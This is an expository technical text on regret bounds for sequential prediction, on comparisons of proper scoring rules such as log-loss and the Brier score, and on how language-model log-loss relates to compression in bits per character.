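Suppose we have $N$ predictors and don't know which will do best. Mix them with equal weights:

$$Q(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N Q_i(x) \;\ge\; \frac1N\max_i Q_i(x),$$

$$-\log_2 Q(x) \;\le\; \min_i\big(-\log_2 Q_i(x)\big) + \log_2 N.$$

The regret is therefore at most $\log_2 N$ bits on every sequence. The mixture is consistent because its prior weights are fixed, so it doesn't need to know the sequence length in advance. Its next forecast is a weighted average of the $N$ forecasts, with weights proportional to the probability that each predictor has given to the sequence so far. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit the bound to De Santis, Markowsky and Wegman (1988).

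Choosing among 1,000 predictors thus adds at most 10 bits at any sequence length. With unequal weights $w_i$, as in Hutter's mixture, the regret against predictor $i$ is at most $\log_2(1/w_i)$.

The bound is exact when the predictors are easy to tell apart. If one assigns probability 1 to all zeros and the other to all ones, their equal mixture has a regret of exactly 1 bit on either sequence. The regret is smaller when the predictors are similar. For example, an equal mixture of constant forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 for the probability of a 1 has a regret of 0.66 bits on 11101111.

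### Coins of unknown bias

There are infinitely many constant forecasts, so the $\log N$ bound doesn't apply directly. For Laplace's rule we can calculate the regret instead. The rule gives a sequence with $k$ ones the probability

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom nk},$$

so the ratio of the best-fit probability to Laplace's is $n+1$ times the chance that the best-fitting coin produces exactly $k$ ones. That chance is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when all the symbols are the same. The worst-case regret is therefore $\log_2(n+1)$, which is 3.17 bits for $n=8$.

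The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, or KT rule, adds 1/2 to each count instead of 1:

$$Q(\text{next symbol is } 1) = \frac{k+\tfrac12}{t+1}$$

after $t$ symbols with $k$ ones. It is the mixture of all constant forecasts under Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight than a uniform prior on coins that nearly always land the same way. Bondaschi and Gastpar (2022), in *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors*, proved that its worst sequences are also the constant ones. Eight ones have probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac56\cdots\tfrac{15}{16} = 0.196$, so the worst-case regret is 2.35 bits.

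| Occurrences of the rarer symbol | Number of sequences | Laplace's rule, regret (bits) | KT rule, regret (bits) | NML, regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.17 | 2.35 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 16 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 56 | 1.49 | 1.88 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 112 | 1.34 | 1.87 | 2.09 |
| 4 | 70 | 1.30 | 1.87 | 2.09 |

The last column is constant because NML divides every best-fit probability by the same sum, 4.245, so the regret is always $\log_2 4.245 = 2.09$ bits. This sum is now called the Shtarkov sum, after Shtar'kov's *Universal Sequential Coding of Single Messages* (1987).

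No predictor can have a smaller worst-case regret than NML. Any other predictor's probabilities also add up to one, so it must give some sequence less probability than NML does, and its regret on that sequence is above 2.09 bits. NML is therefore the only predictor that achieves the minimum. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) shortens the argument to one line by noting that the largest ratio of best-fit probability to predicted probability can't be smaller than the ratio of their sums.

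The minimum worst-case extra loss here depends heavily on just two sequences, those in which all eight symbols are the same. Laplace's rule and the KT rule both have higher loss than NML on those two and lower loss on the other 254. Someone who expects balanced data would do better with Laplace's rule.

The best constant to add also depends on the goal. Bondaschi and Gastpar report that for a binary source the best value is about 0.509 when only the loss on the one symbol after a training sequence counts, rather than the total loss over the whole sequence.

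### Growth with length

| Tosses | Laplace's rule, worst-case regret (bits) | KT rule, worst-case regret (bits) | Minimum (bits) | Minimum per symbol (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.17 | 2.35 | 2.09 | 0.261 |
| 100 | 6.66 | 4.15 | 3.72 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 5.81 | 5.33 | 0.0053 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 10.79 | 10.29 | 0.00001 |

For large $n$, the minimum worst-case regret is about $\tfrac12\log_2 n + 0.33$ bits, which NML achieves. The KT rule's worst case is half a bit higher, about $\tfrac12\log_2 n + 0.83$, and by a theorem in Koolen's slides it never exceeds $\tfrac12\log_2 n + 1$. Laplace's rule has about twice the minimum regret. *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) reports that Krichevsky found the same factor of two in expected extra loss and proved that no predictor can improve on the KT rule's leading term.

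The factor of one half arises because $n$ tosses let us estimate a coin's bias to within roughly $1/\sqrt n$, so we can tell apart only about $\sqrt n$ coins. Setting $N = \sqrt n$ in the $\log N$ bound gives $\tfrac12\log n$. The Shtarkov sum makes this count precise, with about 4 distinguishable coins at 8 tosses and 40 at 1,000.

With $k$ free parameters the count becomes $(\sqrt n)^k$, and the minimum regret grows as $\tfrac k2\log n$ under mild conditions. Jorma Rissanen proved a matching lower bound on redundancy, which Merhav and Feder describe as unusually strong because it holds for almost every source in the class, not only the worst one. A predictor can do much better than this bound on only a small share of the sources.

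The formula leaves out a constant, which can be large when there are many parameters. For the five-symbol Markov chain of the last section, which has 32 parameters, the formula gives 159 bits over 1,000 symbols. A separate KT rule for each of the 32 contexts has a regret of at most 111 bits, because each context occurs only about 31 times on average. For a file of 100,000 bytes, the KT formula in *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (2008) gives a worst-case regret of about 1,410 bits, compared with 2,560 for Laplace's rule.

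For short sequences, a predictor that learns the distribution may have a higher loss than a fixed forecast. On eight tosses, NML has a lower loss than the fair coin only if at least seven symbols are the same. With six of one symbol and two of the other, the best constant forecast has a loss 1.51 bits lower than the fair coin's, but NML's regret is 2.09 bits.

### Context-tree weighting

We usually don't know how far back a predictor should look. Context-tree weighting handles this with what *Context Tree Switching* (2011) describes as a "double mixture", over all the ways of dividing the past into contexts and over the parameters in each context.

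A context here is a string of recent symbols, and a tree determines which contexts to use. One tree might use only the last symbol after a 1 but the last three after a 0. With a maximum depth of five there are 458,330 such trees. The method avoids listing them by storing one number for each possible context, from the empty one up to length five. At full depth the number is the KT probability of the symbols that have followed the context. At shorter contexts it is

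$$\tfrac12\,(\text{KT probability here}) + \tfrac12\,(\text{product of the numbers for the two longer contexts}),$$

where the first term stops and the second looks one symbol further back. The number for the empty context is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence. Each new symbol changes only six of the stored numbers.

Suppose the data come from the sticky source, which repeats its previous symbol with probability 0.9, and we know the symbols just before the sequence starts. The right tree has two contexts and a weight of 1/8 in the mixture, so having to find it adds at most 3 bits of loss. Having to learn the two probabilities adds at most 11 more over 1,000 symbols. The total extra loss is therefore at most 14 bits, compared with up to 111 for the predictor that always uses all 32 contexts.

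### Classes with unlimited parameters

A class can have infinitely many parameters and still allow a small regret. Aggarwal (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction*, studied yes-or-no outcomes whose odds depend on every past value of a random input. The weight of the input from $j$ steps back is unknown but at most $r_j$ in size. Over $T$ rounds the minimum redundancy is, up to constant factors,

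$$\sum_{j=1}^{T}\ln\!\big(1 + (T-j+1)\,r_j^2\big),$$

provided that the limits $r_j$ have a finite sum. Each term is small when the weight is too small for the data to reveal, and learning such a weight costs about as much as ignoring it. If the limits shrink exponentially with $j$, the total grows like $(\log T)^2$. If they shrink like $1/j^2$, it grows like $T^{1/4}$. With only $k$ nonzero limits, the result returns to $\tfrac k2\log T$.

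Jia and colleagues gave an upper bound on the minimum regret for general classes by counting how many predictors are needed to approximate every member of the class to within $\alpha$, comparing the square roots of the forecast probabilities. If the logarithm of this number grows like $1/\alpha^p$ with $p$ at most 2, the minimum regret grows no faster than $n^{p/(p+2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. For $p=1$ that is $n^{1/3}$. The bound isn't always tight. For renewal processes, in which independent random gaps separate the ones, earlier work had shown that the minimum regret is of order $\sqrt n$, but this method gives a bound proportional to $n$.

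When the predictor also sees side information, the regret can depend heavily on whether that information is known in advance. Suppose that a number between 0 and 1 arrives in each round, and its label is 1 if the number lies below some unknown threshold. If the predictor knows eight distinct numbers in advance, only nine label sequences are possible, so the Shtarkov sum is 9 and the minimum worst-case regret is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. But an opponent who chooses each number after seeing the earlier labels can always pick the middle of the range where the threshold might still be. Both labels then remain possible, and the opponent can choose the one that the predictor thought less likely, for a loss of at least 1 bit per round. Over eight rounds, the minimum worst-case regret is therefore 8 bits, which the predictor can achieve by giving each label probability 1/2.

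In *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts*, Liu, Attias and Roy (2024) proved a formula that covers both cases. The minimum regret is the logarithm of the largest Shtarkov sum over all plans for choosing the side information in response to the labels. Under the opponent's plan above, each of the 256 label sequences has a threshold that fits it perfectly, so the sum is 256.

### When no uniform rate exists

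If the class contains Markov chains of every finite order, then for any given sequence, some member fits it perfectly, as noted in the last section. The Shtarkov sum for binary sequences is therefore $2^n$, and the minimum regret is $n$ bits. Even if a source in the class generates the sequence, Merhav and Feder explain that for every length and every predictor, some source in the class makes prediction fail completely. The same is true of the class of all stationary ergodic sources.

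With an unlimited alphabet, the minimum worst-case extra loss can be infinite. *Statistical Physics of Coding for the Integers* (2026) considers distributions on the whole numbers in which $x$ has probability proportional to $x^{-\beta}$, for any $\beta$ above 1. If $\beta$ is chosen to best fit a single number $x$, the probability of $x$ shrinks only about as fast as $1/(x\ln x)$, so the sum of these probabilities over all $x$ is infinite. The sum is also infinite for longer sequences, because the Shtarkov sum for $n$ symbols is at least as large as the sum for one.

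A weaker guarantee is possible for stationary ergodic sources over a finite alphabet. As the sequence grows, the compression algorithm LZ78 approaches the entropy rate of every such source, but the speed depends on the source, so no single length is enough to get close for all of them. LZ78 cuts the sequence into phrases, each the shortest string that isn't already a phrase. For 11101111, the phrases are 1, 11, 0 and 111, with a 1 left over.

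Sagan and Weissman (2024), in *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments*, use the phrases to predict each symbol. The context for a symbol is the part of the current phrase before it, and the predictor adds a constant to the counts of the symbols that previously followed that context. With a constant of 1, the probability of 11101111 is 1/180, a loss of 7.49 bits, compared with 6.17 for Laplace's rule. Every new context starts with no data, which increases the loss on short sequences, but the contexts grow longer as the sequence does.

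Sagan and Weissman proved that the average log-loss of these predictors converges to LZ78's code length per symbol, uniformly over all sequences. In the limit, their loss is no higher than that of any predictor that a finite-state machine can run. Converting LZ78 into a predictor takes one pass and needs no trial compressions, unlike the shortcut for gzip.

Mixtures remain a good choice for rich classes as long as the true source is in the class. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, proved that for any class and any predictor, some mixture of class members has an expected loss over $n$ symbols at most about $8\log n$ higher than that predictor's on every source in the class. This can fail if the source lies outside the class, since for some classes there is a predictor whose regret per symbol goes to zero, but no mixture of members achieves this.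 Ryabko therefore recommends a class large enough to include the source, even if the average excess loss of the best predictor for that class never goes to zero.

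## Why use log-loss rather than another scoring rule?

Infinitely many scoring rules are strictly proper, so the wish for honest forecasts doesn't single out log-loss. Its main rival is the Brier score, which squares the errors of a forecast and adds them up over all possible outcomes:

$$\sum_a \big(Q(a) - y_a\big)^2,$$

where $y_a$ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A predictor that gives a one probability 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.08 if a one comes and 1.28 if a zero comes. The score never exceeds 2, whereas log-loss has no upper limit. (For yes-or-no questions, many authors count only one of the two equal squares, which halves the score.)

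Log-loss and the Brier score both have many users. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its competitor Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses the Brier score in its benchmark for language models that forecast real events.

Every strictly proper rule ranks the true distribution first in expectation, but these rules can rank imperfect predictors differently. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives an example in which the outcomes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, while one forecaster uses a standard deviation of 2 and another uses 1/2. Log-loss ranks the wide forecast higher, by 0.7 bits per outcome. The continuous ranked probability score, a common choice for weather forecasts, ranks the narrow one higher. The spherical score, also proper,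 gives them equal scores.

Scoring rules often disagree only slightly in practice. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, studied five years of multiple-choice exams at Stanford, in which 1,030 students gave a probability to each of four answers. The rank correlation between the logarithmic and quadratic (Brier) scores was as low as 0.906 on single questions, but it was 0.991 for total exam scores.

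### Only the probability of what happened

Suppose a question has three possible answers and the first is correct. One student gives the answers probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. The first student gives the correct answer more probability and so has the lower log-loss, 1 bit against 1.15. But the second has the lower Brier score, 0.454 against 0.5, because the Brier score also depends on how each student divides the remaining probability between the two wrong answers. Bickel notes that students would probably think this unfair.

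A rule is local if the score depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, studied rules for marking students' probabilities and found that, with more than two possible answers, the logarithm is the only rule that is both proper and local. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives a short proof. Let $f(x)$ be the loss when the outcome that occurred had probability $x$, and let three outcomes have true probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. A forecaster who reports $q_1$, $q_2$ and $1-q_1-q_2$ has the expected loss

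$$p_1 f(q_1) + p_2 f(q_2) + p_3 f(1-q_1-q_2).$$

If the rule is proper, this is smallest at the true probabilities, so its derivatives with respect to $q_1$ and $q_2$ are zero there. That gives

$$p_1 f'(p_1) = p_2 f'(p_2) = p_3 f'(p_3).$$

The equation must hold for every choice of probabilities, so $x f'(x)$ is the same constant $a$ for every $x$. Therefore $f(x) = a \ln x + b$, and $b = 0$ if a perfect forecast has no loss.

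This proof assumes that $f$ has a derivative, but McCutcheon showed that the assumption is unnecessary if $f$ decreases as the probability rises. *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) gives a slightly more general form, $a(x) - \lambda\ln Q(x)$ with $\lambda > 0$. The term $a(x)$ depends only on the outcome, so it never affects a comparison between predictors.

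The locality argument fails with two outcomes, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so every rule is local, including the Brier score. Locality can't single out log-loss for one coin toss, but it can for a sequence, since even two tosses have four possible results. Any proper rule that scores a predictor only by the likelihood it assigns to the whole sequence must be a version of log-loss.

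McCutcheon illustrates why a score should be local with an imagined experiment in which someone tosses a coin and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die. The biases of both are unknown. Amy gives probability 0.7 to heads, 0.1 to tails and a six, and 0.2 to tails and another number. Beatrice gives 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Amy's Brier score is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, although they gave heads the same probability and differed only about the die.

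The philosopher James Joyce has defended a requirement that implies the opposite. He argued that the midpoint of two equally inaccurate forecasts should be more accurate than either. Beatrice's forecast is the midpoint between Amy's and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which swaps Amy's last two probabilities, so by this requirement Beatrice should score better than Amy. Joyce's reason is that a random change in someone's probabilities, as likely to move them away from the truth as toward it, should count as a harm. McCutcheon agrees when the change affects the probability of the true outcome, and log-loss does penalize such changes on average. But shifting probability between two outcomes that didn't occur moves Amy neither toward the truth nor away from it.

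### Scoring the rounds or the whole sequence

Suppose that two forecasters predict two binary symbols, and both symbols turn out to be ones.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a one in round 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a one in round 2, after a one | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Probability of a one in round 2, after a zero | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of 11 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Probability of 10 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
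| Probability of 01 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Probability of 00 | 0 | 0.25 |

We can add up the scores of the two rounds, or treat the pair as a single outcome with four possible values.

| Score | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, sum over rounds | 0.640 | 0.680 | A |
| Brier, whole sequence | 0.627 | 0.570 | B |
| Log-loss, sum over rounds (bits) | 1.474 | 1.515 | A |
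| Log-loss, whole sequence (bits) | 1.474 | 1.515 | A |

The two log-loss rows agree because of the chain rule. The Brier rows disagree because the whole-sequence score includes A's forecast for round 2 after a zero, even though no zero occurred. If that forecast had been 0.5 instead of 1, A's whole-sequence score would have been 0.547, and A would have won. This dependence violates Dawid and Vovk's principle that an assessment should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that occurred.

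The same reversal occurs on 11101111. The Brier scores of the eight rounds add up to 2.74 for Laplace's rule and 4.00 for the fair coin. Scoring the whole sequence as one outcome among 256 gives 1.0015 for Laplace's rule and 0.9961 for the fair coin, so the fair coin does better. Laplace's rule gives probability 1/9 to each of the two constant sequences, and the squares of those probabilities raise its score more than making 11101111 over three times as probable as the coin does lowers it.

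Smith and Bickel (2020), in *Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces*, show that under some common rules the ranking of forecasters depends on the scoring procedure as well as on the forecasts and the outcome. They call a rule additive if the score for a joint distribution equals a sum of scores for the marginal and conditional distributions that make it up. They construct several additive rules and prove that only the logarithmic rule satisfies a stricter condition, strong additivity.

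A user of the Brier score can avoid the conflict by always adding up the rounds, and that sum is itself a proper score. But someone must still decide what counts as a round. In McCutcheon's example, one forecaster gives probabilities of 1/3 and 4/5 for rain in New York and Tokyo, another gives 1/2 and 0.52, and it rains in both cities. We treat the two cities' weather as independent. Counting one square per question, as McCutcheon does, the scores by city are 0.484 and 0.480, so the second forecaster wins. If we instead ask whether the two cities will have the same weather and then whether it will rain in New York, the answers give the same information, but the scores are 0.471 and 0.480, so the first forecaster wins. The same problem arises with text, which we could score by letters or by words. The log-loss is the same either way if the probability of each word is the product of the probabilities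 of its letters.

Log-loss is also much easier to compute for whole sequences. A knockout tournament with 64 players has 63 matches and $2^{63}$ possible sets of results. The log-loss of the full set requires only the 63 forecasts for the matches that took place, whereas the Brier score also requires the probability of every other possible set of results.

### Near-certain forecasts

Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, compares scoring rules by which predictors are optimal under each. A predictor is optimal for an infinite sequence under a given rule if its total loss never exceeds that of an ideal predictor by more than some fixed amount. The ideal predictor may take unlimited time to compute.

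Vovk proved that a predictor that is optimal under log-loss is also optimal under every computable proper rule that meets a convexity condition called mixability, such as the Brier and spherical scores. The converse is false. Suppose the sequence is an endless run of zeros, and in round $t$ a predictor assigns probability $(t+1)^{-3/4}$ to a one. This probability falls slowly, and is still about 1 in 32,000 after a million rounds. The predictor's total Brier loss stays finite, so it is optimal under the Brier score, but its total log-loss grows without limit.

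| Rounds | Total Brier score | Total log-loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 | 178 |
| No limit | 3.2 | infinite |

A predictor that always assigned probability 1 to a zero would have no loss under either the Brier score or log-loss. The slow predictor's total disadvantage against it stays below 3.3 under the Brier score, so the slow predictor is optimal by that rule. Under log-loss, the disadvantage grows without bound, so the slow predictor is not optimal. When a zero occurs after the slow predictor gave a one a small probability $p$, the log-loss is about $p$ nats, but the Brier score is only $2p^2$. The totals differ because these probabilities have an infinite sum, while their squares have a finite sum.

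The theorem concerns infinite sequences and ignores constant factors, so it doesn't determine which of two predictors is better on a particular file. It also depends entirely on near-certain forecasts, since Vovk shows that all smooth rules in this class accept the same predictors if every forecast lies between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. In compression, though, a good predictor saves the most bits on near-certain forecasts, and an arithmetic coder that used the slow predictor would write about 178 bits where almost none were needed.

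### Zero and tiny probabilities

The usual complaint about log-loss is that the penalty is infinite if even one outcome that was given probability 0 occurs. Even Shuford and colleagues wondered how anyone could give a student a score of minus infinity. Vovk says that good machine-learning algorithms often have an infinite average log-loss on large test sets, and that this is an important reason for the Brier score's popularity. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from classification models, reports the Brier score beside log-loss because it doesn't need numerical clipping (moving probabilities away from 0 before taking the logarithm).

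McCutcheon replies that the infinite penalty is easy to avoid, because an outcome given a probability of one in a trillion adds only about 40 bits to the loss. He also considers the penalty fair, because someone who gives an outcome probability 0 would bet against it at any odds and keep accepting such bets even after losing them.

The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that log-loss is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. He argued that we rarely have good grounds for choosing $10^{-5}$ over $10^{-10}$, yet the choice can decide which of two theories scores better. McCutcheon answers with a coin that can land heads, tails or "other", where the true probability of "other" is $10^{-5}$. A forecaster who gives "other" a probability of $10^{-10}$ has an expected extra loss of only 0.00015 bits per toss, and lowering that probability to $10^{-50}$ raises the extra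 loss to only 0.0015 bits.

This answer is convincing for long-run averages but less so for small test sets. If "other" occurs once in 1,000 tosses, the forecaster that gave it probability $10^{-10}$ incurs 16.6 bits more loss on that toss than the one that gave it $10^{-5}$, and that toss could decide the comparison. When a few outcomes dominate a log-loss total, we should report them separately.

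Selten derived the Brier score from four axioms, and log-loss fails only neutrality, which requires that if one of two theories is true, the expected extra loss of the false one doesn't depend on which one is true. Log-loss fails because its expected extra loss is the KL divergence, which can change when we swap the two distributions. McCutcheon replies that neutrality conflicts with additivity. Suppose one forecaster gives probability 1/2 to an event whose true probability is 1/4, and another gives 1/4 to an independent event whose true probability is 1/2. Their expected extra Brier scores are equal, at 0.125. Now let each also forecast the other's event with its true probability. Scored on the four joint outcomes, their expected extra Brier scores become 0.063 and 0.078. Their expected extra log-losses are 0.189 and 0.208 bits both before and after.

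### What capping and smoothing cost

Capping the log score avoids infinite losses, but the capped score is no longer proper, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. FluSight, the influenza forecasting competition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, capped the loss at 10 nats. Under that cap, someone who believes an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance expects a loss of 0.00102 nats for reporting that probability and 0.00100 for reporting 0. Reporting 0 gives the lower expected loss for any event less likely than about 1 in 8,000.

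Smoothing by the scorer has a similar effect. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), on forecasting deaths in armed conflicts, describes a log score over 11 bins in which a perfect forecast is scored as if it gave the outcome a probability of 1,001/1,011, a loss of 0.014 bits. If a scorer replaces every probability $q$ for a yes-or-no event with $0.99q + 0.005$, then to get the best expected score, a forecaster who believes 0.8 should report 0.803, and one who believes anything below 0.005 should report 0.

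Predictors can also smooth their own forecasts, as Laplace's rule does by adding imaginary counts, and the score remains proper. But smoothing limits how well they can do on predictable data. If no symbol may have a probability above 0.99, the loss is at least 0.0145 bits per symbol, or 14,500 bits over a million symbols, even if the sequence is perfectly predictable.

### Near misses

If a forecaster expects 60 hospital patients and 61 arrive, log-loss depends only on the probability given to 61, regardless of the probability given to 60. Ignoring nearby values doesn't matter for text, whose symbols have no natural order, but it can matter for counts, dates and temperatures.

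Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. One has a mean of 60, and the other has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The lower forecast has the smaller log-loss, 9.37 nats against 9.69, because its longer tail gives 190 slightly more probability. The higher forecast has the better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9. This score measures roughly how far the forecast distribution lies from the outcome, so smaller is better. If the count were hospital beds, a planner who prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 128 beds under the higher forecast and 118 under the lower. Neither is nearly enough, but the higher forecast is more useful.

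Until the 2018/19 season, FluSight tried to build this credit into the logarithm itself by adding the probabilities of the outcome's neighbors to that of the outcome, for example the weeks just before and after the peak of the flu season. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, showed how a forecaster could exploit this. Suppose you believe that the peak is equally likely to come in week 3, 4 or 5. An honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.27 nats, while claiming to be certain of week 4 has a loss of 0 in all three cases. Bracher then optimized a real team's forecasts for 2016/17 in this way, and the average score improved on all seven targets. He strongly doubts that any team did this on purpose, but a team that tuned its model to the official score might have moved toward such forecasts without realizing it.

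The continuous ranked probability score is proper, but Du disputes that it rewards near misses. Suppose the possible outcomes are the numbers 1 to 7 and the result is 4. One forecaster gave 2 and 6 probability 1/2 each, and the other gave 4 probability 0.4 and 7 probability 0.6. Under the ranked probability score, the version for discrete ordered outcomes, the first forecaster scores 1.00 and the second 1.08. Lower is better, so the forecaster who gave the result no probability gets the better score. This happens because 4 lies at the center of the first forecast, and results near the median score well even when the forecast gives them no probability.

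Du adds that the distance between a forecast and the outcome depends on the scale. Wind power rises with the cube of wind speed, so a forecast of one is also a forecast of the other, but in one of Du's examples the continuous ranked probability score ranks one forecaster higher for speed and the other higher for power. Differences in log-loss stay the same after any smooth one-to-one change of scale. This is a good argument for log-loss when nobody knows how people will use the forecast, but it is weaker when the use determines the scale, as when a hospital needs to know how many beds to prepare.

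### The decision the forecast serves

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1, and two forecasters give it probabilities of 0.02 and 0.2. The forecast of 0.02 has the lower expected Brier score because it is closer to 0.1. The forecast of 0.2 has the lower expected log-loss because it is wrong by a factor of two instead of five. Its expected log-loss is 0.053 bits higher than that of the true probability, compared with 0.122 bits higher for the forecast of 0.02. Which forecast is better depends on the user. Someone who should buy insurance when the risk is above 5% would wrongly go without it if they relied on 0.02, while someone who should cancel a trip only when the risk is above 15% would cancel unnecessarily if they relied on 0.2.

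*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), on forecasting tournaments, compares how much each rule penalizes the same small error at different true probabilities. The Brier score penalizes it equally at every probability. The spherical score penalizes it most near 1/2, so it may suit questions such as whether a coin is slightly biased. Log-loss penalizes it in proportion to $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the true probability, so the penalty is nearly 13 times as large at $p = 0.02$ as at $p = 0.5$.

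Log-loss offers some protection when the decision that the forecasts will inform is unknown. Painsky and Wornell (2018) proved in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the expected excess under any smooth, convex and strictly proper loss is at most a constant times the KL divergence. If a predictor's excess log-loss goes to zero, its excess under all of those losses therefore does too. The converse is false. A forecast of 0 for an event with probability 0.01 has an expected excess of only 0.0002 under the Brier score, but an infinite one under log-loss. However, log-loss approaches its minimum more slowly. The theorem also doesn't imply that the predictor with the lower log-loss is better for a given purpose, as the forecasts of 0.02 and 0.2 show.

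If the costs of the decision are known, it is better to score with them directly. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) notes that researchers have built proper rules from a decision maker's utility function, but that most people still pick a standard rule, and that there is very little literature on how to choose. For Kelly's gambler, who reinvests everything, building the rule from the utility function gives log-loss.

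Bounded scores are a sensible choice when the data may contain errors. A good model may give a mistyped value almost no probability, and that one value can then dominate the model's total log-loss. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) recommends a family of scores for such cases that limits the influence of any single improbable observation. Log-loss also requires a full predictive distribution, which some forecasts don't provide. Teams in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, for example, submitted ranges, such as an interval with a 95% chance of containing the number of deaths.

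Log-loss can also cause trouble when we add it to another reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains language models to state how confident they are in their answers, with one reward for a correct answer and another for accurate confidence. Let a model choose an answer that has probability $p$ of being right and report $p$ honestly. With the Brier score, the expected total reward is $p^2$, so a better answer always earns more. With the logarithm and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, it is

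$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is −0.05 for an answer with a 1% chance of being right and −0.31 for one with a 27% chance. The model does better by giving an answer that it knows is almost certainly wrong, and saying so.

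## What do log-loss figures for language models show, and do real files match them?

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average log-loss of 2.56 nats per token for Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories. That is 3.69 bits per token, or about 1 bit per character, compared with 8 in a plain text file. An arithmetic coder using this model could therefore shrink the stories to about an eighth of their size. However, the receiver would need a copy of the model, which is thousands of times larger than the stories, and would have to compute exactly the same probabilities as the sender.

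### Bits per token and bits per character

Developers train a language model to lower its average log-loss on a large collection of text. Delétang and colleagues point out that this also minimizes the compressed size of that text. Training software usually uses natural logarithms, so developers mostly report the loss in nats per token.

Each model comes with a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and different tokenizers cut the same text differently. OLMo 2, an openly published model, has 100,278 distinct tokens, which cover 4.79 characters each on average in web text, according to Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. As with perplexity, averages per token can't rank models with different vocabularies, because the models make different numbers of predictions on the same text. Dividing by characters instead of tokens solves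 the problem:

$$\text{bits per character} = \frac{\text{total log-loss in bits}}{\text{number of characters}} = \frac{\text{bits per token}}{\text{characters per token}}.$$

Suppose two models both lose 3.69 bits per token. On a text of 1,000 characters, the first loses about 1,230 bits if its tokens average 3 characters, and the second loses about 770 if its tokens average 4.79. Zhong and colleagues assume 3 to 4 characters per token, which gives 0.92 to 1.23 bits per character for the Reddit stories. Scheibner and colleagues found 4 to 5 characters per token for their models and texts, which would give 0.74 to 0.92. Counting the characters in the actual text avoids this uncertainty.

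Work on compression often uses bits per byte. UTF-8, the most common text format, stores an English letter in one byte and a Chinese character in three, so bits per byte and bits per character are nearly the same for English but not for Chinese. Dividing bits per byte by 8 gives the compressed size as a share of the original, so a file compressed to 1 bit per byte is 12.5% of its original size.

Details of the measurement also matter. In *Information Capacity*, Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) compared 56 open models on texts of 1,024 tokens. They left out the first token because most language models need at least one earlier token to make a prediction. They also discarded some entries of each model's output, which is slightly longer than the vocabulary, and calculated the probabilities with more precision than the models use internally. A real file must include the first token, but this adds little.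 Encoding it with equal probability for each of 100,278 tokens would take 16.6 bits, or 0.016 bits per token over the whole text.

A score based on tokens also slightly understates the probability of the text, because the same characters can be split into tokens in different ways, and their probability is the sum over all the splits. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) gives the example of "bedrock", which may be one token or two. If a model gives the single token a probability of 0.0010 and "bed" followed by "rock" a probability of 0.0001, the word has probability 0.0011 and a log-loss of 9.83 bits. But the tokenizer always produces the same split, and if that is the single token, the score is 9.97 bits. The compressed file also uses 9.97 bits, because the arithmetic coder reserves part of its interval for a split that never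 occurs. Adding up every split of a long text is impractical, and Brown and colleagues judged that for their model one split had nearly all the probability.

The choice of vocabulary wouldn't matter to a perfect predictor, since tokenizing loses no information, but it matters to real networks. Delétang and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on 100 MB of Wikipedia and tested them on a 1 GB file that begins with the training text. Switching from single characters to a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens reduced the compressed size from 22.9% to 19.3% of the original for a network with 200,000 parameters, but increased it from 6.4% to 9.0% for one with 38 million.

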